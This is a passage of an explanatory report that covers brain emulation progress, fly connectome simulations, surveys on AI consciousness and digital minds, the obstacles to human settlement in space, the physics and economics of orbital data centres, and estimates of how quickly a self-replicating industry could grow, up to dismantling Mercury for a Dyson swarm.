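Only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample have been fully checked. But mapping is getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron and recent zebrafish work about $100. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and that estimate is probably too low because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

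Computing power looks like less of an obstacle. The web edition estimates that a human-scale model would need about 10¹⁹ operations per second and one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). These figures are rough, and the two editions' figures for a mouse differ by a factor of 50 to 100. Storing the data and moving it between chips are now harder than doing the arithmetic.

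Zanichelli and colleagues regard the shortage of data as a more fundamental limit. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain, though too slowly to catch individual signals, and about half of a worm's neurons. Few datasets include both the wiring and the neural activity of the same animal. Recording every neuron in a living mammal may not be possible for the foreseeable future. The researchers therefore propose studying how structure determines function in small animals, then using the results to fill in missing data for large ones. This would work only if the rules found in flies and fish also apply to people. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

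### A fly's brain in a virtual body

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems attracted a lot of attention with a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to groom itself and ate. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team connected an existing model of about 140,000 brain neurons to an existing virtual body. A handful of the brain's outputs steered the body, and controllers trained to imitate real flies moved the legs. The team set the strength of these connections by hand. It described the fly's vision as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affected behaviour, and said that hunger, hormones and learning were largely missing.

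The company had also announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, which led to a rebuttal titled *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Another team soon got a network based on a worm's connectome to control a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. If a network with a worm's wiring can be trained to make a virtual fly walk, a video of a walking fly is poor evidence that the brain model behind it is right. The same caution applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which builds the fly's wiring into a controller for its body.

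In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by leaving their network untrained. They modelled 172,433 neurons from one female fly's brain and nerve cord, kept the settings of an earlier model, and put the network in a virtual body. Twenty simulated flies then looked for 32 sources of odour behind walls in nine arenas and reached 95 per cent of them. When the researchers shuffled which neurons were connected, while keeping each neuron's number of connections, the flies reached only 18 per cent. They reached 2 per cent when the researchers switched off the senses and replayed the original leg movements.

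The shuffled flies had the same body and the same rules for moving it, so the real wiring must have made most of the difference. But the researchers had designed those rules, including which neurons decide how sharply the fly turns. The model also got some things wrong:

- Of 15 pathways with known effects in real flies, only seven passed the test that the researchers had set in advance.
- An odour set off 68 per cent of the cells in a region where 5 to 10 per cent respond in a real fly. To fix this, the researchers had to weaken one class of connections to 15 per cent of their original strength.
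- A neuron that calms this region in real flies excited it in the model, because software had misidentified the chemical it releases.
- The signal for an escape jump didn't get through until the researchers added an electrical connection that the map doesn't show.

*The cyborg fly* (2026) describes simulations of a female and a male fly nervous system, connected to bodies with engineered replacements for the parts that produce movement. Reflexes still worked in the simulations, but coordinated movement required these replacements.

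These results make it more believable that a scan could capture much of what a brain does. But a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a person would want their copy to keep their memories and personality as well as basic behaviours such as finding food. None of the experiments tested whether the virtual fly feels anything.

### What would count as evidence in an AI?

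Training AI systems on data is a much shorter route to capable machines than emulating brains, but it is harder to tell whether the resulting systems feel anything. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are weak evidence, because it learned to talk from people who have feelings and could describe pain convincingly without feeling any. Its developers can also train it to claim or deny feelings. The same statements would be stronger evidence if they came from a system that had never encountered human talk about experience.

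An AI's abilities aren't much better as evidence that it has experiences. In a survey reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), most members of the public thought that an AI would need experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. AI researchers did not reach a majority for any ability on the list. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents argued that enough intelligence brings consciousness by default. Others replied that if today's AI has no experiences, it already shows that intelligence can exist without experience. But the two sides also disagree about whether today's AI has experiences.

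Another approach is to look inside the system for processes that theories of consciousness associate with experience. Respondents mentioned self-monitoring and certain kinds of recursion. Some also thought that training an AI in complex environments, with rare and delayed rewards, resembled the pressures that shaped animal minds. But AI acquires its abilities in a different order from animals, so it may lack some structure that consciousness needs. Each of these signs is only as reliable as the theory behind it, and if experience requires living cells, all of them would be weak evidence that a computer is conscious.

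A few respondents suspected that we keep raising the standard for calling an AI conscious. They said that if today's systems had appeared suddenly five or ten years ago, we might have called them conscious. That could mean we are ignoring evidence that has built up gradually, or that we used to be too easily impressed. Both the AI researchers and the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey gave a median chance of 60 per cent that we could tell if an AI had experiences.

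### What do the experts expect?

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They recruited participants through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts, and by approaching people who had written about consciousness and AI welfare. The group included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The survey counted only digital minds that could be benefited or harmed at least about as much as a typical human.

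| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% |
| Will anyone ever create one? | 73% |
| Created by 2025 | 4.5% |
| Created by 2030 | 20% |
| Created by 2040 | 40% |
| Created by 2050 | 50% |
| Created by 2100 | 65% |
| Created before AGI | 27.5% |

Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, with a median estimate of 88 per cent, against 70 per cent for machine learning systems. But they expected brain simulation to take longer, and gave it only a 15 per cent chance of producing the first digital mind, against 50 per cent for machine learning.

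For the questions on growth, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system and would exist by 2040. They then estimated how long after its creation all digital minds together would have as much capacity to be benefited or harmed as a given number of humans. The median estimates were one year for 1,000 humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. Some respondents expected far slower growth, and the average for a billion humans was 89 years even without those who answered "never". Assuming a date of 2040 or earlier also favours fast growth, because digital minds that arrived by then would probably be fairly easy to make.

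The respondents were less sure whether these lives would be good. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median for total welfare ten years after the first digital mind was 5 and the average was 4.4, just above neutral. One in five expected a negative total. Optimists thought developers might design digital minds to enjoy their work, partly because contented ones might be more productive, or digital minds might be able to adjust their own feelings. Pessimists worried about painful training, dull work and owners who saw them only as tools. Only 52 people answered this question, which used the same assumption about 2040.

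Caviola and Saad say that their survey sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. People who dismiss the idea are unlikely to join a research group on digital minds or spend an afternoon forecasting their welfare. Most respondents had some connection to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), the web forum LessWrong or AI safety. These communities may have made respondents more confident, or they may have attracted people who had already thought hard about the subject. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

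The median answer for 2040 was about 50 per cent among both digital minds researchers and AI specialists, 35 per cent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among professional forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to prove anything, but the gap shows how much the overall median depends on who took part. The survey also lowered the estimates by excluding minds with less capacity for welfare than a human, and many respondents lowered theirs to allow for a catastrophe that would stop anyone from building digital minds.

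Dreksler and colleagues had a larger sample that was harder to bias in this way. In May 2024 they emailed randomly chosen authors from leading AI conferences and a journal, telling them only that the survey was about AI. Of those who received the invitation, 582 researchers (6.2 per cent) responded. The team also surveyed 825 American adults. Their definition was broader too, and included any subjective experience.

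| AI has subjective experience | AI researchers, median | US public, median |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

These figures are close to Caviola and Saad's, so interest in digital minds is probably not the only reason for their high estimates. But the agreement isn't strong confirmation, because the two surveys share an author and the response rate was so low that the researchers who answered may differ from those who didn't. AI researchers are also not experts on consciousness, and the public gave much the same forecasts, which suggests that the researchers may have no special insight into the question. The medians also don't show how sceptical some researchers were. Half the AI researchers put the chance that AI will never have experiences at 10 per cent or less, but the average was 29 per cent because a minority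 were far more doubtful.

The surveys are good evidence that informed people take digital minds seriously, but much weaker evidence that digital minds will exist by 2050, because more computing power won't produce them if Searle or Seth is right.

### What if the machines feel nothing?

A computer might do everything a mind does without any subjective experience. Such machines could run mines, design better machines and launch probes, and they could talk about sunsets if they had learned to from people. Several of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought that economically valuable work doesn't require subjective experience, so companies would have little reason to build it in, even if they knew how.

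Even if functionalism is true, the civilisation could have very few digital minds for its size. Chalmers's argument covers systems organised like a conscious brain, and an AI built to run a factory might be organised quite differently. Brain emulations could then be conscious while most of the AI around them was not.

If experience depends on living matter, people who destroyed their brains to upload themselves would not survive. Their copies would still say they were grateful and recommend the procedure, which would make others more willing to upload. Any remaining biological humans and animals would have experiences, but a civilisation that replaced them all with digital minds would have none, even if its records were full of descriptions of feelings.

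Some respondents thought that advanced AI might create conscious minds later, out of curiosity or because some people wanted them. But an unfeeling AI would need a reason to do this, and it would have no experience of its own to compare the results with. Whether such a civilisation would have any value is an ethical question, but most respondents doubted that anything could benefit or harm a computer without experience.

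## Would people or machines leave Earth?

Machines already operate throughout the solar system, while people have never gone further than the Moon. A spacecraft full of computers needs electricity, a way to get rid of heat, and parts that can withstand radiation. People also need air, water, food, far heavier shielding and probably some gravity. A settlement can last more than one generation only if its people can have healthy children there.

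### What a human settlement needs

The International Space Station recycles most of its water but still depends on deliveries from Earth. Biosphere 2 was an attempt to do without outside supplies, but it ran short of oxygen. Soil microbes consumed oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and bare concrete absorbed carbon dioxide that the plants could have turned back into oxygen. After about 16 months, oxygen had fallen from 21 per cent of the air to about 14 per cent, and the managers had to pump more in.

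Weightlessness weakens the body. Without enough exercise, astronauts can lose 1 per cent or more of the bone in their hips each month, so station crews exercise for about two hours a day. The longest single stay in space lasted 437 days. Researchers know much less about the partial gravity that settlers would live in. The Moon has a sixth of Earth's gravity and Mars a little over a third. Only the twelve Apollo astronauts who landed on the Moon have lived in either, and none stayed much longer than three days.

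Radiation is a bigger problem for people than for chips. On Earth, about ten tonnes of air above every square metre of ground protects us. Settlers would need roughly six metres of lunar or Martian soil overhead to match that, so they would probably live underground. Google's study *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) assumes that its chips would have shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, which weighs 27 kilograms per square metre. It estimates that about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) would get through each year in the chosen orbit. A person behind the same shielding would receive more than twice as much radiation in one year as NASA allows an astronaut in a whole career.

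Nobody has been conceived or born in space, and no other mammal is known to have gone from conception to birth there. The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith began as enthusiasts for settling space, but in *A City on Mars* (2023) they conclude that settling Mars soon would be a bad idea, and the lack of evidence about reproduction is one of their main reasons. Unlike an adult settler, a child born on Mars would have had no say in the risk to their bones, and measuring that risk would take years of animal research. The Weinersmiths also doubt that a small colony could survive without Earth, and they worry that states would come into conflict over territory. They would rather do the research first and then send many people at once.

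### Murphy's test and the replies to it

Tom Murphy's doubts go further. On Do the Math, he says he would be more easily persuaded, though still far from convinced, if he saw a colony that had supported itself for decades on Mount Everest or ten metres under the sea. Both places are much easier to live in than Mars. This is a reasonable test of what people can do, but the lack of such colonies is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly anyone has a reason to build one when a town on Everest, for example, could get its food from the valley.

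The astrophysicist who debated Murphy replied that some of our ancestors, about 3.2 million years ago, must have thought that leaving the trees was a delusional fantasy. Murphy answered that his opponent had picked one venture that succeeded and ignored the countless ideas that came to nothing. Murphy is right, and the same objection applies to most arguments that defend an idea by citing people who were mocked before they succeeded, such as the Wright brothers.

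There are better replies to the biological objections. A rotating habitat can replace gravity. At two turns a minute, people living 225 metres from its centre would feel their full Earth weight. Soil or water can block radiation, and a device on NASA's Perseverance rover has already made small amounts of oxygen from Martian air. None of this requires new physics, and a habitat with full gravity and thick shielding would remove the two most obvious reasons to fear for a pregnancy. But it would be some 450 metres across even without the shielding, about four times the length of the space station. The biological objections are therefore largely about cost, at least for people willing to live in a rotating habitat instead of on Mars.

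### Rockets and astronauts in late 2026

The cost of reaching orbit fell more than tenfold over a couple of decades, to $1,500 per kilogram in 2021, according to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*. The review counts 271 launches worldwide in 2024. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* reports that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket alone made 165 in 2025. Falcon 9 reuses its lower stage, or booster, but throws away the upper stage that carries the cargo to orbit.

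SpaceX designed its much larger rocket, Starship, so that both stages could fly again. On its 15th test flight, on 13 and 14 November 2026, the upper stage circled Earth 14 times and returned to the launch site, where mechanical arms on the tower caught an upper stage for the first time. A low-fuel alarm interrupted the booster's return, and SpaceX lost it over the Gulf of Mexico. The company had caught boosters three times before, but it has not yet recovered both stages from one flight or flown an upper stage twice. It also hasn't demonstrated refuelling in orbit, as The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026) points out. The version of Starship meant to land astronauts on the Moon can't get there without refuelling.

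In April 2026, four astronauts flew around the Moon on NASA's Artemis II mission. According to an October update from NASA (2026), a crew will practise docking with two companies' test landers in Earth orbit in 2027, and a Moon landing should follow in 2028. *When will NASA launch Artemis III* (Lada, 2026) says that two people would spend about a week near the Moon's south pole. *NASA Artemis III explained* (Geo News, 2026) reports that outside experts doubt the 2028 date and that China aims to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030.

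Even if everything goes to plan, this amounts to a few people making short visits. Robots are cheaper to send, but governments don't always choose them. The Stanford review says the Trump administration has moved NASA's priorities heavily towards sending people to the Moon and Mars, at the expense of robotic exploration and space science. Governments might keep a small crew on the Moon for decades for prestige, without the base becoming a settlement.

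### Plans for data centres in orbit

Companies want to put computers in orbit because sunlight is plentiful there and new data centres on Earth face local opposition and long waits for electricity. In January 2026, SpaceX applied for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company calling this the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* puts each satellite's peak power at 250 kilowatts. A million of them would produce 250 gigawatts, which would be a very small step, since the Sun gives off more than 10¹⁵ times as much.

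The FCC, which licenses American satellites, approved the plan on 25 November 2026. SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive the usual deployment deadlines, but it will lose the licence if its first satellite isn't working by November 2033. SpaceX told investors to expect the first launches as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*.

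The hardware already in orbit is tiny by comparison. Google's first test satellite, launched in October 2026, has four AI chips and about one kilowatt of solar power, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links between them. The start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one Nvidia chip in 2025 and aims to launch a second in 2027. It eventually wants to build large stations from modules of about 40 megawatts each.

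### The physics of an orbital data centre

In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026), a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, works out what it would take to supply one megawatt to computers in orbit. This is a small example, since a large AI data centre on Earth uses hundreds of megawatts.

**Sunlight.** The data centre would need 5,640 square metres of solar panels. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,361 watts per square metre, so the panels would intercept 7.7 megawatts, and one megawatt would reach the computers. Most of the rest is lost because the solar cells can't convert it to electricity, and the design also has to allow for ageing panels, charging batteries and running the spacecraft. An orbit that follows the line between day and night gets almost constant sunlight. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from the research group Forethought, estimates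 that a panel there collects three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth.

**Heat.** Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. A vacuum has no air or water to carry that heat away, so it has to leave as infrared light. A surface radiates power P = εσAT⁴, where A is its area, T is its temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the surface radiates. Because power rises with the fourth power of temperature, a slightly warmer radiator can be much smaller. Radiating the one megawatt in Turyshev's case takes 2,500 square metres of radiator.

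The formula also gives a rough check on SpaceX's design. New Atlas reports 110 square metres of double-sided radiator per satellite, and Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan* reports that the computers draw 120 kilowatts. If both faces radiate, with ε at 0.9, the radiator must run at about 48°C to shed that heat, which is reasonable because Forethought puts the practical limit for the coolant at 40 to 60°C. Shedding the full 250 kilowatts would take about 113°C, which is too hot for the chips, so the satellite couldn't run its computers at that power continuously. The calculation ignores heat arriving from the Sun and Earth, and if the 110 square metres already counts both faces, even 120 kilowatts would be too much.

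**Radiation.** Google's researchers tested one of their AI chips in a proton beam. The chip would absorb about 750 rad over five years in orbit. Its memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, but the chip had not permanently failed even at 15,000. Silent errors, which are wrong results given without warning, happened about once every 17 rad, or roughly nine times a year in orbit. That rate hardly matters when a model is answering questions, but the researchers say its effect on training needs more study. Google was testing its own chip on the ground, and the satellite it launched in October should provide better evidence.

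Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kilograms of spacecraft per kilowatt of computing. At 40 kilograms, a one-gigawatt data centre would weigh 40,000 tonnes and take about 270 Starship flights to launch, at 150 tonnes per flight. Each of SpaceX's satellites would weigh nearly five tonnes at the same ratio. If they lasted five years, as Starlink satellites do now, keeping a million of them working would take about 18 Starship flights a day. Forethought says approvals for Starship's launch sites currently allow 145 flights a year. SpaceX may build lighter satellites, but they would have to be more than 40 times lighter to stay within that limit.

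### Would it be worth the money?

Everyone who has done the calculations agrees that launch prices must fall substantially. Lux Research's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Future of AI Infrastructure?* puts current Falcon 9 prices at $3,000 to $3,500 per kilogram, well above the Stanford figure.

| Estimate | Dollars per kilogram | What the price would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Turyshev | 250–1,000, including building the spacecraft | The most an orbital data centre could bear against infrastructure costs on Earth, before communications and operations |
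| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | 200 | Launch costs roughly comparable to energy bills on Earth |
| Forethought | About 100 | The whole data centre costs about the same as one on Earth |
| Lux Research, on Starcloud | About 30 | The price Starcloud's concept assumes |

Forethought estimates that Starship would cost about $228 per kilogram if each booster flew ten times and each upper stage flew once, or $93 if both flew ten times. The catch in November therefore matters, though a single catch provides little evidence about whether a heat shield can survive ten trips without expensive repairs. Google's researchers expect a price of $200 per kilogram by about 2035 if prices keep falling by 20 per cent each time the total mass launched doubles. They estimate that this would take around 180 Starship flights a year.

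Chip failures also add to the cost of computing in orbit, because failed chips are not replaced as they would be on Earth, and the panels and radiators that served them go to waste. Forethought assumes that 9 per cent of chips fail each year, based partly on failures in one of Meta's large computing clusters, so a satellite would lose about 38 per cent of its computing power in five years.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a more sceptical assessment in June 2026. *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) cites a calculation that one orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square metres) of radiators. By Turyshev's figures, that area would cool about 80 megawatts. The radiators' weight is a better objection than their size. The space station's radiators get rid of about 13 watts per kilogram, so each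 kilowatt of computing would need 77 kilograms of them, more than Turyshev allows per kilowatt for the entire spacecraft. Forethought thinks carbon-fibre panels could cool a kilowatt with about six kilograms, but nobody has flown radiators like that on the scale needed.

Tokos is more convincing about incentives. She argues that a company can raise its valuation and gain power over competitors with a technology that may not work. SpaceX featured orbital data centres prominently when it sold shares to the public in June. According to City Journal's *Data Centers in Space?*, SpaceX itself warned investors of "unproven technologies".

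She also worries about collisions. One bad collision could produce fragments that cause others. About 11,000 satellites were active in 2025, and SpaceX's plan would multiply that number by about 90. Forethought found no confirmed case of debris disabling a Starlink satellite in roughly 27,000 satellite-years, but orbits in that period were far less crowded than they would be under SpaceX's plan.

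Forethought doubts that orbital data centres will provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but thinks they could account for much of the new capacity built in the 2030s. Turyshev expects them to begin with work suited to space, such as processing images before a satellite sends them to Earth. His narrower forecast seems safer while launch prices are still many times too high.

### The likely mix, and how far it is from self-copying industry

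For the next few decades, the population off Earth will probably be a few visiting humans and very many machines. Machines don't face the biological problems that humans do in space, and some may have paying customers. If computers can host minds, digital minds could live in orbit long before anyone raises a child there. Large human settlements would need much cheaper transport and people who want to live in space enough to pay for the shielding.

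None of the orbital computing projects would start an industry that can build more of itself. Factories on Earth would make every chip, solar cell and radiator, so SpaceX's fleet could grow only as fast as those factories and its rockets allowed. Even repair in orbit is a long way off, and a self-copying industry would also have to make the replacement parts. According to the Stanford review, only a handful of missions have shown an early ability to approach other spacecraft and work close to them, and the consultancy BCG expects maintenance in orbit to take at least ten more years to mature.

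## How fast could industry spread through the solar system?

Industry in space could grow much faster than any fleet launched from Earth if it made its own machines and workers. Nobody has built such an industry, so most estimates start from factories on Earth.

A firm that doubles its machines today usually needs more people to run them. Damon Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Robots and AI would be workers that an economy could build, like any other equipment. The economy could then use its output to build mines, factories, robots and chips together, and the bigger it became, the more it could build each year. If it doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times as large after ten years and a million times as large after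 twenty.

Robot labour could also be cheap. Binder, a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour. It would earn back its price in about six weeks. But the whole economy could not double that quickly, because more robots need more factories, power stations and mines.

None of this requires new inventions once robots can do every job. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not.

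### From AI-directed workers to tiny machines

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages.

1. **AI-directed human labour.** AI watches people work through cameras and microphones, advises them as they go, and reorganises whole factories. The note estimates that workers become twice as productive, that better management triples output, and that people who leave office jobs for manual work double it again. The note rounds the product to a one-off gain of about ten times.
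2. **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots take over the remaining physical work. No single robot copies itself, but a network of factories can make all the parts and machines needed for another network. The number of robots doubles in roughly a year at first.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build things on a very small scale, and doubling takes days or weeks. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so nature has already produced complex things that multiply this fast.

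The one-year estimate is based partly on American manufacturing, which takes about two years to produce value equal to that of its buildings and equipment. Better direction by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four. A second method, which adds the time needed to build new factories to the time a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself, gives a similar answer. The note isn't entirely consistent, because its appendix ends by giving "a few years" as the expected time for initial doublings. The world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently.

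Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings of the robot population. They extrapolate this from today's fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion, about as many as 5 per cent of Earth's sunlight could power. The doubling time falls to a few days on their cautious assumptions and to less than a second on their aggressive ones. Nobody could build a factory in under a second, so the trend must break down at some point, but we can't predict that point from past prices. Their limit of days or weeks, based on fruit flies, is safer, but fruit flies eat food that other organisms have made, while a growing industry must also build the smelters that produce its materials.

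### Calculating how fast factories can copy themselves

Binder's estimates don't depend on prices continuing to fall. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what about 400 industries bought from one another in 2017. Other tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine, also worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder applies his method to an economy without human workers. The condition for steady growth with nothing left over for consumers is:

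x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. Ax is the output used up in production, such as the ore used to make steel, and Dx is the output that replaces worn-out equipment. K is the equipment each industry needs per unit of yearly output, and g is the growth rate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is only one industry, and it needs 50 cents' worth of equipment to produce a dollar of output a year. Out of each dollar, it uses up 50 cents of its own product and spends 10 cents on replacements. The remaining 40 cents buys new equipment, so the growth rate g is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8 a year. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or 0.69 / 0.8, about ten months. With 400 industries, a computer finds the mix of output that lets them all grow together as fast as possible.

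The speed depends on what the automated economy looks like. All the growth rates below are Binder's, and the first four assume that factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, with costlier mining and construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with some output going to consumers | 0.32 | 26 months |
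| Current technology, without offices and other things only human workers need | 1.15 | 7 months |
| The same, electrified and powered by solar panels | 0.48 | 17 months |
| Existing and older methods, chosen to suit robots | 1–2 | 4–8 months |

Solar power slows growth because today's panels take a lot of energy to make. The solar power industry would need about 1.6 years to produce the energy it takes to build another one, compared with about a month for power generation at present. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth but would emit enormous amounts of carbon dioxide.

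Older production methods can help industry grow when robot labour is cheap, because many of them need more labour and less machinery. A steel mill in 1947, for example, used more workers and less machinery per tonne than a modern one. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder lets each of 97 industries use the best method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. He also assigns each industry its own construction delays, which matter more when growth is fast. If the economy doubles every ten months, a factory that takes two years to build ties up materials that could have contributed to more than two doublings.

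These are maximum rates for an economy already arranged for growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* shows that today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast. Binder estimates that if AGI arrived now, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

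The calculation shows how fast automated factories could multiply if people built them and reinvested what they produced, not that people will do so. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum likewise commented that we can learn very little from Binder's work about how likely an industrial explosion is.

### Solar panels that repay their energy in ten days

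Binder then asks how far better technology could loosen the limit on energy. He designs a solar panel that is little more than a plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre. It lasts one year instead of 25, which is long enough if the power supply doubles every few months.

Making a square metre of this film would take about 4.1 megajoules. At a sunny site it would deliver about 40 watts averaged over day and night, or 3.5 megajoules a day, so the panel alone would generate the energy used to make it in little more than a day. Including batteries, cables and 1,000 kilometres of transmission line raises this to about ten days. Binder estimates that the energy supply could double about every 16 days after accounting for the factories that make the equipment and the time needed to build everything.

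That figure is a limit on the energy supply alone, and the whole economy would probably grow more slowly. Binder finds that, with current technology, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, so doubling would still take five or six months. Making machine tools and steel would then become the bottleneck. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with the faster energy system, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, because they have much longer supply chains. The solar design includes parts that nobody has proved at scale. A catalyst in its batteries would have to last a year, but tests so far have run for only hundreds of hours.

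### Taking Mercury apart

Far more energy is available in space than on Earth. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out how to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The paper proposes using the energy to launch probes to other galaxies, but the swarm could also power other projects.

Their collectors would be large, thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass would provide 3.92 kilograms for each square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

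Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

1. A third of the sunlight that hits the collectors becomes usable energy back at Mercury.
2. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface.
3. A tenth of the energy throws material into space, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing it or is lost.
4. It takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in the right orbit.
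5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

Each new collector supplies energy to lift more of Mercury. On these assumptions, the planet would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. A third of the Sun's output is about 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts, enough for a Type II civilisation on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale.

A rough calculation by hand gives a similar answer:

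1. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Spread over the sphere, that is about 9,000 watts per square metre.
2. One square kilometre of panels catches 9 billion watts and delivers 3 billion.
3. A tenth of that, 300 million watts, goes into lifting. At 9 megajoules per kilogram, it lifts 33 kilograms a second.
4. Five years of lifting moves 5.3 billion kilograms. Half of this is usable, and at 3.92 kilograms per square metre it makes about 670 square kilometres of collectors.

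Each five-year round therefore multiplies the swarm by about 670. The complete swarm covers 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. Only a third of 1 per cent of it is built after five rounds, but the sixth is more than enough to complete it, for a total of 30 years.

The hand calculation is cruder than Armstrong and Sandberg's model, which tracks the power supply and the planet's shrinking mass over time. It assumes that everything lifted during a round becomes a collector when the round ends, but material lifted in the fourth year wouldn't be ready until the ninth. Applying the full five-year delay to every kilogram gives about 36 years for lifting the whole planet. Mercury's gravity weakens as it loses mass, but this shortens the time by only about half a year. The calculation also assumes constant sunlight for the first panels, although a night on Mercury lasts about 88 Earth days. The close match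 with 31 years is therefore partly luck, and the check supports a figure of a few decades under the stated assumptions.

The exact numbers don't affect the result much. If each round produced only a tenth as many collectors, the job would take ten rounds, or 50 years. The result depends much more on whether machines can keep multiplying at all. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate the available energy but assume that the mines, launchers and factories will grow along with it.

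Binder's growth rates offer a way to test that assumption. Growing from one square kilometre to the full swarm takes about 55 doublings, which would take 33 years at 7 months each or 80 years at 17 months each. But Binder's figures describe American industry, which has air, water, roads and a wide range of suppliers. Sunlight is more than six times as strong at Mercury as at Earth, but nobody has run a factory there, so 80 years could easily be too optimistic.

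Other proposals are more cautious. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) describes a much smaller swarm, built on Mars, that could meet Earth's energy needs about 50 years after the first spacecraft left. The timetable assumed that a large spacecraft would land on Mars in 2024, which didn't happen. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes factories that astronauts would guide and closely monitor, because fully robotic ones are beyond current technology. It suggests that fully robotic factories might come only in the very distant future, after people had built a Dyson swarm, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's plan requires that automation before the swarm can be built.

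### Keeping the swarm intact, and Earth alive

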